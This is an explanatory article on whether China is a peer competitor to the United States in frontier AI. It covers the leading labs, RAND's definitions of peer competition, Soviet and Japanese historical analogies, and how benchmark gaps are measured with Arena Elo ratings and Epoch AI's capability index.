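# Whether China is a peer competitor in frontier AI, and how analysts judge it

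## Frontier AI and the American and Chinese companies that build it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Governments and analysts disagree about whether China is the equal of the United States, a close follower, or a rival whose progress depends on American chips and the output of American models.

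"General-purpose" means one system can write software, answer questions, interpret images and work through long tasks with little supervision. Nearly all frontier models are large language models. They first learn to predict how a text continues, then learn through further training to follow instructions and solve problems.

The frontier is a relative standard, so a model can fall behind it without changing. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because American companies had since released newer models.

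### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need computing power, data, researchers and algorithms. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips that perform vast numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), a statement to a US House committee, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, describes American data centres with hundreds of thousands of such chips.

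Training data is mostly text and computer code, along with images and video. Developers count text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. They collect data from the web, buy it, and increasingly use existing models to generate it, which is called synthetic data.

AI development depends partly on researchers choosing what to try and noticing what works, which outsiders find hard to observe. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training work on ByteDance's models, gave an example in a speech printed at length in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026). Zhu said that by the second half of 2024 the leading laboratories had already bet on letting models compute for longer before they answer. A company with the same chips could have judged differently and missed this approach.

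Algorithms are the methods used to design and train a model. Chan notes that many Chinese laboratories rely on a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parts to process each token. The model keeps the capacity of a very large system but needs far less calculation per token.

These inputs can partly substitute for one another, so any one of them is a poor guide to the finished model. Companies can use compute to produce data, though Zhu estimated that a company wanting 100 trillion tokens of synthetic text may have to generate 1,000 trillion to get them. Good engineering can also get more out of the same chips. ByteDance says the training system it built in 2023 used more than 55% of its chips' theoretical capacity, at least 1.3 times the share used by the main open-source systems at the time. For that one job, this is roughly equivalent to having 30% more chips.

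Unlike chips, methods also spread between companies. In late 2024 ByteDance proposed Hyper-Connections, a way of widening the channel that carries information from one layer of a model to the next, and reported that some models trained 1.8 times as fast with it. DeepSeek, a competitor, developed the idea further and used it in its V4 models.

### Training a model and running it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which contain nothing useful before training. In pre-training, computers gradually adjust these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust them again by rewarding the model for correct answers, working code and finished tasks.

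Post-training, the second stage, can produce a new flagship model by itself. On its Kimi site, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro, its strongest model, as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using its finished parameters to answer a request. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time somebody types a question. The bill can be large for a company with many users. ByteDance's models power products with hundreds of millions of users, such as the chatbot Doubao, according to ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). Using more computation during inference also usually improves a model's answers to hard problems. A shortage of chips can therefore limit a laboratory to smaller training runs and make its service slower or weaker.

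Prices are only a rough guide to what a model costs to run, because a company may sell below cost to win customers or charge well above cost when it has no close rival. In September 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.60 per million output tokens for its V4.1-Flash model at off-peak hours (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...*). In October, the price for Kimi K3.1 Pro was $10, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

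### Open-weight and closed models

After training, a model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file. If the developer publishes that file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access through an app or a programming interface. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is open-weight, and its licence permits commercial use. Developers of open-weight models may still keep the training data and code private.

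Most of the top American models are closed, while many Chinese companies have made open weights part of their commercial strategy. Chan links this to a drive for adoption, because cost-conscious developers can get a capable model for free and adapt it. The American companies earn far more directly from the use of their models.

One large exception to the national pattern came in November 2026, when Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max without the weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Earlier Qwen flagships had been open. The company said smaller models in the series would soon be available to download, according to Сизов (2026) in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*.

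Outsiders comparing the two countries can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like, but they can examine a closed one only through whatever access the company sells. An open-weight model also runs on the user's chips, so a firm in Japan can use a Chinese model heavily without drawing on any computing power in China. A growing number of American start-ups build products on Chinese models.

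### The main laboratories

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, come up throughout the comparison. OpenAI set off the present competition when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google builds its Gemini models mainly at its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceXAI also released frontier models in 2026.

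Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are start-ups from Beijing, and Z.ai still uses its original name, Zhipu, in China. Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger and, unlike the start-ups, can pay for AI research with income from other businesses. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud computing business, and ByteDance created TikTok.

| Company | Country | Strongest public model, early December 2026 |
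|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro or V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance | China | Seed 2.1 Pro |

A list like this goes out of date within weeks. On 23 October, Willison compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with American rivals including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both of which had successors by early December.

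DeepSeek's entry is a judgement call. According to the release log that DeepSeek (2025) keeps up to date, V4-Pro became generally available on 13 August 2026. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September and updated it on 17 October. DeepSeek's own results put V4.1-Flash ahead of some American models, but the early outside evidence Franzen saw pointed to good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability.

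Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, adding the ability to interpret images and take in about a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). It is the company's first flagship model with a "loop" design, which saves memory by passing information through the same parameters more than once. Z.ai says it is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters, according to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). The company's existing base model has 745 billion. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reported that Z.ai's managers expected to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December.

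ByteDance's flagship, Seed 2.1 Pro, looks old compared with these other models. It dates from 23 June (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*), and Zhu says the firm is concentrating its resources on a larger successor.

### How the question became urgent

In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Many people in the industry then assumed that Chinese laboratories would stay well behind. DeepSeek upset that assumption on 20 January 2025 with R1, a model that cost less than similar American ones, and the news shook stock markets around the world. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. It came so close to the newest American models that Ryan Fedasiuk of the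 American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, declared the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag out of date. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Fedasiuk as writing that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks".

Fedasiuk titled that report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Less than five months later, Zhu, who had strong commercial reasons to promote a Chinese laboratory, told young researchers that ByteDance was not at the front of the current wave and that a fairly large gap still separated it from the frontier laboratories. 王 printed the speech.

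Fedasiuk and Zhu can both be right. Fedasiuk was judging what one company's finished model could do in one particular month. Zhu was talking about another company, and mostly about what helps a company build models: a technological head start, years of research and engineering experience, and ample resources.

To be a peer competitor of the United States in frontier AI, China must be able to contest the American position for years, with the outcome in real doubt. A tie on one indicator cannot show that. Two models may earn the same score even though one laboratory worked out its own methods and the other trained its model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. The two laboratories may have different prospects for their next models. Zhu refused to use distillation mainly because it raises results quickly but leaves a team unable to tell whether its own pre-training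 was any good.

A shortfall on one indicator does not prove that China isn't a peer, either. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba planned a little over $53 billion across three years. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if only computing power and a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) mattered. But Chan says Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines such as robots. China already leads on some measures of adoption. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, though that lead has little bearing on which country's best model is stronger.

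## What makes a state a peer competitor

How much a lead in downloads or a shortage of chips matters depends on how the term "peer competitor" is defined. American defence planners adopted the term in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union's collapse left the United States without an equal. In an annual report to Congress in 1998, Defense Secretary William Cohen said that a global peer competitor might emerge after 2015, and that some people saw China and Russia as candidates.

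The best-known definition comes from *The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. The study defines a peer competitor as a state, or several rivals acting together, with "the power and motivation to confront the United States on a global scale". The challenger must be able to sustain the confrontation strongly enough that the result of a conflict is in doubt even if the United States uses its resources well and in time. *Winning Before the Fight* (Byorick, 2017), a monograph written at the US Army's staff college, quotes this definition and adds that the Pentagon's own doctrine mentions emerging peer competitors without explaining what makes a state one.

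Each part of the definition excludes some states. France has nuclear weapons that could devastate American cities, but it doesn't want to confront the United States. North Korea is hostile but not strong enough. A state that dominates its own region but can't act far from home lacks global reach, and one that could fight hard for six months but would then run out of money lacks staying power.

A challenger doesn't have to be equal to meet RAND's requirement that the outcome be in doubt. A state with a one-in-three chance of prevailing would meet it. The definition sets no threshold for doubt, so analysts who agree on all the facts can disagree about how much is enough.

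RAND's definition is also stricter than it looks, because the comparison is with the United States at full effort, regardless of what Washington is doing at the time. A Chinese laboratory might match American ones while it can buy American chips and fall behind once it can't. Under the definition, China's status depends on how its laboratories perform without those chips.

The definition needs adapting for AI because Szayna and colleagues had war in mind, and no single battle decides the competition in frontier AI. The nearest equivalent to a war whose outcome is in doubt is a competition in which the United States could not count on keeping the best models and their economic and military benefits. Because companies build these models, a strong Chinese model adds to China's power only to the extent that Chinese firms, officials or soldiers can use it.

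Szayna and colleagues focused mostly on how a state becomes a peer. They call a state with the potential to do so a "proto-peer", and the dominant power a "hegemon". Too much confrontation by the hegemon may turn a neutral state into an enemy, and too much conciliation may speed a competitor's growth. A government can therefore harm its own interests by labeling a state a peer competitor too early or too late.

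### Near-peers, pacing challenges and fast followers

A near-peer can seriously challenge the leader in some respects but falls short of equality overall. Byorick defines a near-peer by geography, as a state with the forces and the will to confront the United States successfully in its own region, but without the ability to sustain operations elsewhere once American forces built up. RealClearWorld's *China Is No Longer a “Near-Peer” Competitor With U.S* (2023) describes the Pentagon's long-standing use of the phrase more vaguely, as implying similar capabilities but never an equal footing.

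Analysts use the term loosely, even at RAND. A RAND review of research on the rivalry quotes a 2019 study by James Dobbins, Howard Shatz and Ali Wyne that calls China "a peer competitor". In *Understanding a New Era of Strategic Competition*, Mazarr, Frederick and Crane (2022) wrote of "near-peer rivals China and Russia", although China had not become weaker in between. Readers therefore have to check what an author means by either phrase.

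"Pacing challenge" is a planning term for the rival against which the Pentagon measures its forces and sets its priorities. According to the Human Security Centre, the Biden administration applied it to China in its 2022 defence strategy and described Russia only as an "acute threat". A pacing challenge could be stronger or weaker than the United States, as long as it is the most demanding rival. "Rival" is broader still and covers any state whose aims clash with another's.

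The term "fast follower" comes from business, where it describes a company that lets another bear the cost and risk of inventing something, then quickly produces its own version. A fast follower can stay a few months behind the leader for years. A follower that needs the leader's products or published methods for each new step would struggle to keep up if the leader withheld them, even if the two look nearly equal from outside.

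### What American officials called China in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, called China the "most capable strategic competitor" of the United States. According to Dawn, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment concluded that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

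The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy*, published in December 2025, used "near-peers" to describe trade between the United States and China. It said that a relationship that began between a rich country and a very poor one had become "one between near-peers". The Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a “near-peer”* also reads the phrase as an admission that China now has comparable economic weight. People who quote it as a verdict on technology are stretching it. The White House claimed that America "still holds the dominant position in the key technologies that the world needs" and described American AI as superior.

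A month later the Department of Defense published its *2026 National Defense Strategy*. In a passage that ThePrint quotes, the department ranks China second in the world "by any measure" and describes it as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century. The passage also mentions China's serious economic, demographic and social problems. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that works on nuclear strategy, objected that the ranking is plainly false if nuclear weapons count as a measure of power, because Russia has far more of them than China.

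The Pentagon also dropped the term "strategic competitor", as Bonny Lin and Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington point out in *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*. They think the milder language was probably meant to leave President Trump room for manoeuvre before a planned visit to China. They quote a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies who saw a "significant softening of U.S. rhetoric" but no sign that Washington had stopped trying to contain China in the region.

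In March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" of the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That phrase ranks China above every other challenger but doesn't specify how far its AI capabilities are from those of the United States.

If Lin and Hart are right about the diplomacy, official labels are weak evidence of what China can do, because officials can change them to suit a president's travel plans even when nothing has changed in China's laboratories.

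### Gross power and net power

The Pentagon's phrase "by any measure" leaves out a long argument about which measure to use. Most calculations of national power add up a country's assets, such as economic output, military spending or soldiers. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that this is like judging a company by its sales and ignoring its costs. A government must feed, police and protect its people before it can spend anything on competing abroad, and a poor country with a huge population uses up much of its output on these needs. Beckley therefore proposes measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities.

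Nobody keeps accounts of national liabilities in that form, so Beckley multiplies total output (GDP) by output per person as a rough substitute. GDP stands for size and output per person for efficiency. Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, one with a billion people and the other with 100 million. On Beckley's measure, the less populous country is ten times as strong because its output per person is ten times as high.

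The choice of measure greatly affects how China compares with the United States. At $30 trillion, the White House's figure, American GDP is about 1.6 times China's roughly $19 trillion, but the American score on Beckley's measure is about ten times as high as China's. Adjusting for lower prices in China raises its GDP to around $41 trillion. China is then more than a third ahead on GDP, while the United States still leads by a little over two to one on Beckley's measure. These are rough calculations, but they show that the result depends heavily on which measure analysts use and whether they adjust for prices.

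Beckley finds that net measures predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over two centuries better than gross ones. When Japan invaded China in 1937, for example, China had many more people, a sizeable economy and a large army, but Japan was much more efficient and had more to spare for fighting, as an InDepthNews article on Beckley's work explains. Japan won most of the early battles but never forced China to surrender, which suggests that size also matters in a long war.

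The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* supports Beckley with a separate analysis. It examines a standard index of national capability built from gross quantities and finds strong indications that the index either underrates the United States or overrates China and the Soviet Union.

There is a version of the same problem in AI. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and needs 70,000 of them to answer its users' questions. It has 30,000 left for training and experiments, fewer than a company with 50,000 chips and hardly any users. A count of each company's chips would put them in the wrong order for predicting who trains the better model. But users also bring in money, and their questions show a company what to improve, so it would be a mistake to treat them purely as a cost. (One could say the same about a country's population.)

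### Having resources and using them

Subtracting costs doesn't show what a state does with the resources left over. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), another RAND study, begins with two countries that looked strong on some standard indexes. The Soviet Union fell apart from within, and Iraq's armed forces proved useless when war came.

Tellis and colleagues divide national power into three parts. The first is resources, which include technology, enterprise, skilled people, money and raw materials. The second is performance, which covers how much pressure a country faces from abroad and how well its government and society turn resources into something usable. The third is military capability, which repeats this process on a smaller scale, since an army has to turn the budgets, recruits and equipment it receives into units that can fight.

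They admit that nobody can compute national power automatically from this scheme, and that it suits close study of a few countries, one at a time. Because the scheme is so detailed, two careful analysts may look at the same country and come to different conclusions. Anyone can calculate Beckley's formula in a minute, but it doesn't account for a government that is unusually good or bad at using what it has.

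In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2016) argue that turning a big economy into a first-rate military has become harder because modern weapons are so complex. They also argue that China started from a lower technological level relative to the leader than earlier challengers did, and that it faces a larger American military lead. They wrote before large language models, and it isn't obvious that their argument applies to AI. A trained model is a file that is easy to copy, but getting an air force to rely on it in combat could still take as long as introducing a new aircraft.

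Tellis and colleagues assume that the ability to fight is the ultimate measure of national power. That measure is too narrow for AI, which has so many civilian uses. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, puts more weight on how widely a technology spreads through an economy than on who invents it.

### Four tests for frontier AI

The RAND definition and the dispute over power suggest four tests for China in frontier AI: closeness, independence, staying power and conversion. Motive hardly needs a separate test, since Beijing has said it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. It is less clear what Beijing is competing for, and if Chan is right about its priorities, that affects which results matter most.

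**Closeness** is how far the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. Analysts express it either as a score gap, the difference between two models' results on a given date, or as a capability lag, the time China takes to reach a level the United States has already reached. The two can move in opposite directions. If models improve faster than before, a follower can cut its lag from eight months to six and still face a larger score gap, because the leader now improves more in six months than it used to in eight.

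**Independence** is whether China could continue developing frontier AI without inputs that the United States can withhold. Complete self-sufficiency would be an unfair standard because the United States would fail it too. The White House lists Taiwan's dominance of chip production and American access to rare earths among its concerns. An input matters if the other side controls it and the follower can't replace it in time. For a Chinese laboratory, such inputs might include advanced chips, the tools for making them, and the outputs of American models.

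Analysts can't observe independence directly, because a full cut-off hasn't happened, so they have to infer it from partial cut-offs, stockpiles and the quality of substitutes. A laboratory may also need American inputs to reach a certain level but not to stay there, because it would keep its trained models and experienced staff if it lost its suppliers.

**Staying power** is the ability to keep pace for years as the cost of competing rises. It depends more on growth rates than on totals. Suppose the leader triples its computing power every year, and the follower has a third as much, which is what the leader had a year ago. If the follower also triples its computing power every year, it stays one year behind, with a third of the leader's total. If it only doubles its computing power, then after three years it has about a tenth of the leader's total and is just over two years behind. Progress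 doesn't depend only on chips, and a follower with better methods could do better than this. But the example shows that a follower can hold a steady lag despite a large, permanent shortage of chips, while a small difference in growth rates makes the lag increase.

**Conversion** is whether good models make the country richer or its armed forces stronger. It also covers most of what RAND meant by global reach, because a state can gain influence abroad when foreign companies and governments build on its technology. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of conversion, because a country could have the best model in the world and benefit little if its hospitals, factories and ministries didn't use it.

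A bad result on one of these tests can undermine a good result on another, so the results don't add up to a score. For example, a laboratory that is two months behind but would stop improving without American chips can stay that close only as long as the US government allows it to get them.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Four years is a long lag by the standards of AI, but it was shorter than Washington expected. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

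The Soviet nuclear program's independence also looked doubtful. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and Soviet engineers copied the design closely for their first test. They also used uranium that Soviet forces had seized in Germany. Historians usually estimate that spying saved them a year or two.

But the Soviet Union had its own physicists and reactors, and soon its own uranium mines, so there was little Washington could cut off. The Soviets tested an improved design of their own in 1951 and their first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American one. Copying had sped up a programme that was already able to work independently. Zhu objects that distillation leaves a team unable to judge its own pre-training, which raises the worry that copying in AI may instead make developers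 less able to work independently.

The Soviet Union took longer to convert the bomb into military power than to catch up on the bomb itself. At the end of 1949 the United States had roughly 170 warheads, while the Soviet Union had a handful at most and no reliable way of delivering them to American cities. It gained that ability over the next decade or so, first with bombers and then with missiles, and by the late 1970s its arsenal was as large as the American one. Few would deny that the Soviet Union was a peer by then, at least militarily.

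The original lag in nuclear weapons stopped mattering because deterrence has a threshold. Once a state can destroy its enemy's main cities even after a surprise attack, a better bomb adds little. Whether frontier AI has similar thresholds is one of the main uncertainties in judging China's position, and the answer probably varies by use. A model that is good enough to schedule a factory's deliveries will still be good enough a year later, even if American laboratories have released better ones. In cyber warfare, however, the second-best system might be worth very little against the best. And if AI speeds up AI research, a short lead could grow into a long one before the follower reaches any threshold.

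The Soviet case also fits Beckley's approach poorly. By most estimates the Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of the American one, and output per person was lower still, so on net resources the country should have been a weak challenger. But a determined government can fund one priority at its people's expense, and the Soviet government did so for four decades. The strain contributed to the collapse that Tellis and colleagues use as a warning, but forty years of competition easily meets RAND's condition of a sustained challenge.

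### Japanese memory chips

In the 1980s, Japan's chipmakers were ahead, at least in DRAM, the working memory of nearly every computer. The American company Intel had sold the first successful DRAM chip in 1970. By the mid-1980s, NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and other Japanese companies were making more reliable chips at lower prices, and Intel left the DRAM business in 1985. At their peak, Japanese firms held about three-quarters of the world market.

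In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign chips. Two years later the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara argued in *The Japan That Can Say No* that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

Ishihara had identified a way Japan might turn market share into strategic power, but the Japanese government did not want to use it. Japan was a treaty ally that hosted American troops and spent only about 1% of its national income on defence. When the United States complained that Japanese companies were selling chips below cost, Japan signed an agreement in 1986 to monitor prices and open its market further to foreign suppliers. A peer competitor with three-quarters of a vital market would have had less reason to give way.

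Japan's record on independence was mixed. Nikon and Canon made some of the world's best machines for printing circuits onto chips, but Japanese computer makers still followed American designs closely. In 1982, the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's trade secrets.

Japan's lead in DRAM did not last. South Korea's Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and a year later American companies regained first place in semiconductors as a whole. Much of their recovery came from microprocessors, a more profitable product that Intel had focused on after it gave up memory. Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012. Japanese firms' lead in DRAM had been real, but the more valuable part of the industry was growing elsewhere. China's lead in downloads of open-weight models could also turn out to be a real lead in a less valuable part of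 the AI industry.

China differs from Japan, however, in motive. It has no alliance with the United States to restrain it, and its armed forces are a potential customer for whatever its laboratories produce. According to Dawn, American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that the People's Liberation Army probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, impersonate people and support cyber attacks. A narrow Chinese lead would therefore worry American planners more than Japan's much larger lead did.

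## The performance gap on public benchmarks and leaderboards

Closeness is the easiest of the four tests to quantify. In 2026 analysts put the best Chinese models 2.7%, 3% or 6% behind the best American ones, or behind by a few weeks or seven months. These estimates differ partly because analysts used different scales, and some measured a gap in scores while others measured a lag in capability.

Analysts calculate both score gaps and time lags from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, or from leaderboards, which rank models by their results. They can calculate a score gap from just two scores from the same day, but for a lag they also need the leader's past scores.

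### Elo scores from human votes

Arena is a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns these votes into Elo scores, a kind of rating invented for chess. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten votes for each one it loses, and a model with no lead should win half.

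The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), used Arena to compare the two countries. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Under Arena's rating formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. Someone who tried each model a few times might not notice the difference.

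The survey also expresses the 39 points as a lead of 2.7%, but that percentage means very little because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, its predictions would stay the same but the American lead would shrink to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%.

Comparisons with earlier years can make this worse. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) set the 2.7% beside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But the 2023 figures are differences in benchmark scores, a different measure from the 2.7%, so subtracting the 2.7% from them doesn't show how far China has caught up.

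Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". That is reasonable as a comparison with 2023, when the American lead on Arena was large, but it describes the year before the survey came out less well. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405, so voters were split almost evenly. The gap then rose and fell, and by March 2026 it was 39 points.

Arena also has trouble separating very good models, because many people ask ordinary questions that several models answer well, and their votes then come down to taste. Stanford HAI used the version of the ratings that adjusts for style, which should stop a model from gaining votes through length and formatting alone. The survey also cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies can test variants of a model privately and found that training on Arena data can improve results on tests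 derived from it. Neither problem is specific to China. Meta, an American company, disputed accusations that it had tuned special variants of its Llama 4 model for the leaderboard.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also publishes the gap as a percentage. It was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a new low of around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September.

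The gap probably did narrow, since Chinese companies released several strong models in those months. Bloomberg's figure is harder to interpret, because neither article explains what it is a percentage of. ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, a leaderboard that scores models on correct answers. If Bloomberg's figure compares such scores, a gap of 3% could be small or large. Suppose the best American model gets 95% of the questions right and the best Chinese model gets 3% fewer, or about 92%. The Chinese model then makes more than one and a half times as many mistakes, which would matter more than the difference in scores to a company that wanted an AI system to work unsupervised.

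### Why easy tests make gaps look small

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Suppose one model's odds of answering a question correctly are always four times another's. On a hard test where the weaker model gets 20%, the stronger one gets 50%, a gap of 30 points. On an easy test where the weaker model gets 95%, the stronger one gets just under 99%, a gap of less than four points, even though the difference in ability is the same. Gaps also shrink on extremely hard tests, where the same two models might score 1% and 4%.

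A follower will therefore seem to catch up on any benchmark that stays in use long enough, even if it is still as far behind the leader as before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Scores can also rise because of contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. If the follower's training data contain more of those questions than the leader's, the gap in scores shrinks further.

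Epoch's answer to saturation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains clearly. (scaling01 is a pseudonymous blogger.) Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with ability. In simplified form, the predicted score is

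$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* its slope. A computer finds the values that fit all the published results best. A point gained on a nearly saturated test then counts for more capability than a point gained in the middle of the range, and Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

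The ECI's zero is arbitrary too. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. So percentages of an ECI score would be as meaningless as percentages of an Elo score, and Epoch reports gaps in months or points instead.

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI calculates China's lag behind the United States in four steps:

1. For each country, list the models that had the highest ECI score from that country when they came out. Drop the first model on each list, since it probably wasn't at the true frontier.
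2. For a given day, take the best Chinese score so far.
3. Find the last day on which the best American score was the same or lower. Scores within one point of each other count as the same.
4. The time between those two days is the lag. Repeat this for every day and take the average.

On 1 December 2025, the best Chinese score was about 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. With the one-point tolerance, an American model had to score above 146.3 to count as better. The first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short at 144.0. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first model to pass the threshold, with 146.8. The lag on 1 December was therefore 229 days, or about 7.5 months.

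Since 2023 the average gap has been seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. The high came in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. These figures run to December 2025, so they don't include the models that revived the debate in 2026.

The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. Anyone can therefore make the lag look short by measuring it on a release date, or long by measuring it the day before. Epoch's average avoids this problem, but most headlines don't use one.

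On Epoch's scale, China's lag since 2023 has always been under two years, and through the end of 2025 it was always more than three months. By contrast, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind.

Estimates of the gap on a single day are much less reliable than the average. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max's score ran from 139.8 to 153.2. According to Epoch, the world's best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers nearly a year of progress.

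Small revisions to the scores can also change the measured lag. When Epoch later refitted the index with more data, o3 rose to 147.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, rose from 144.6 to 146.5. The two models were now within a point of each other, so o3 no longer counted as better, and the lag for that same day fell from 7.5 months to less than six.

### Epoch's figures for 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones. From 1 January to 28 May, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. The average score gap was eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

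This is close to a comparison of the two countries, because the leading open-weight models in those months were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American. Epoch's newer figure of four months is not directly comparable with its earlier figure of seven, because the newer calculation is more lenient to the follower. Epoch refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

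Applying the older one-point rule to the newer scores gives a similar answer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first American model to score more than a point higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. So the lag was five months when Kimi K2.6 came out and a little over six by 28 May. Dividing the average gap of eight points by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months.

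China's lag in the first half of 2026 was probably around five to seven months when measured by a strict rule, slightly shorter than the average for earlier years. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and American companies don't release all their best models. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, estimated a lag of about eight months.

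### Kimi K3 and the choice of benchmarks

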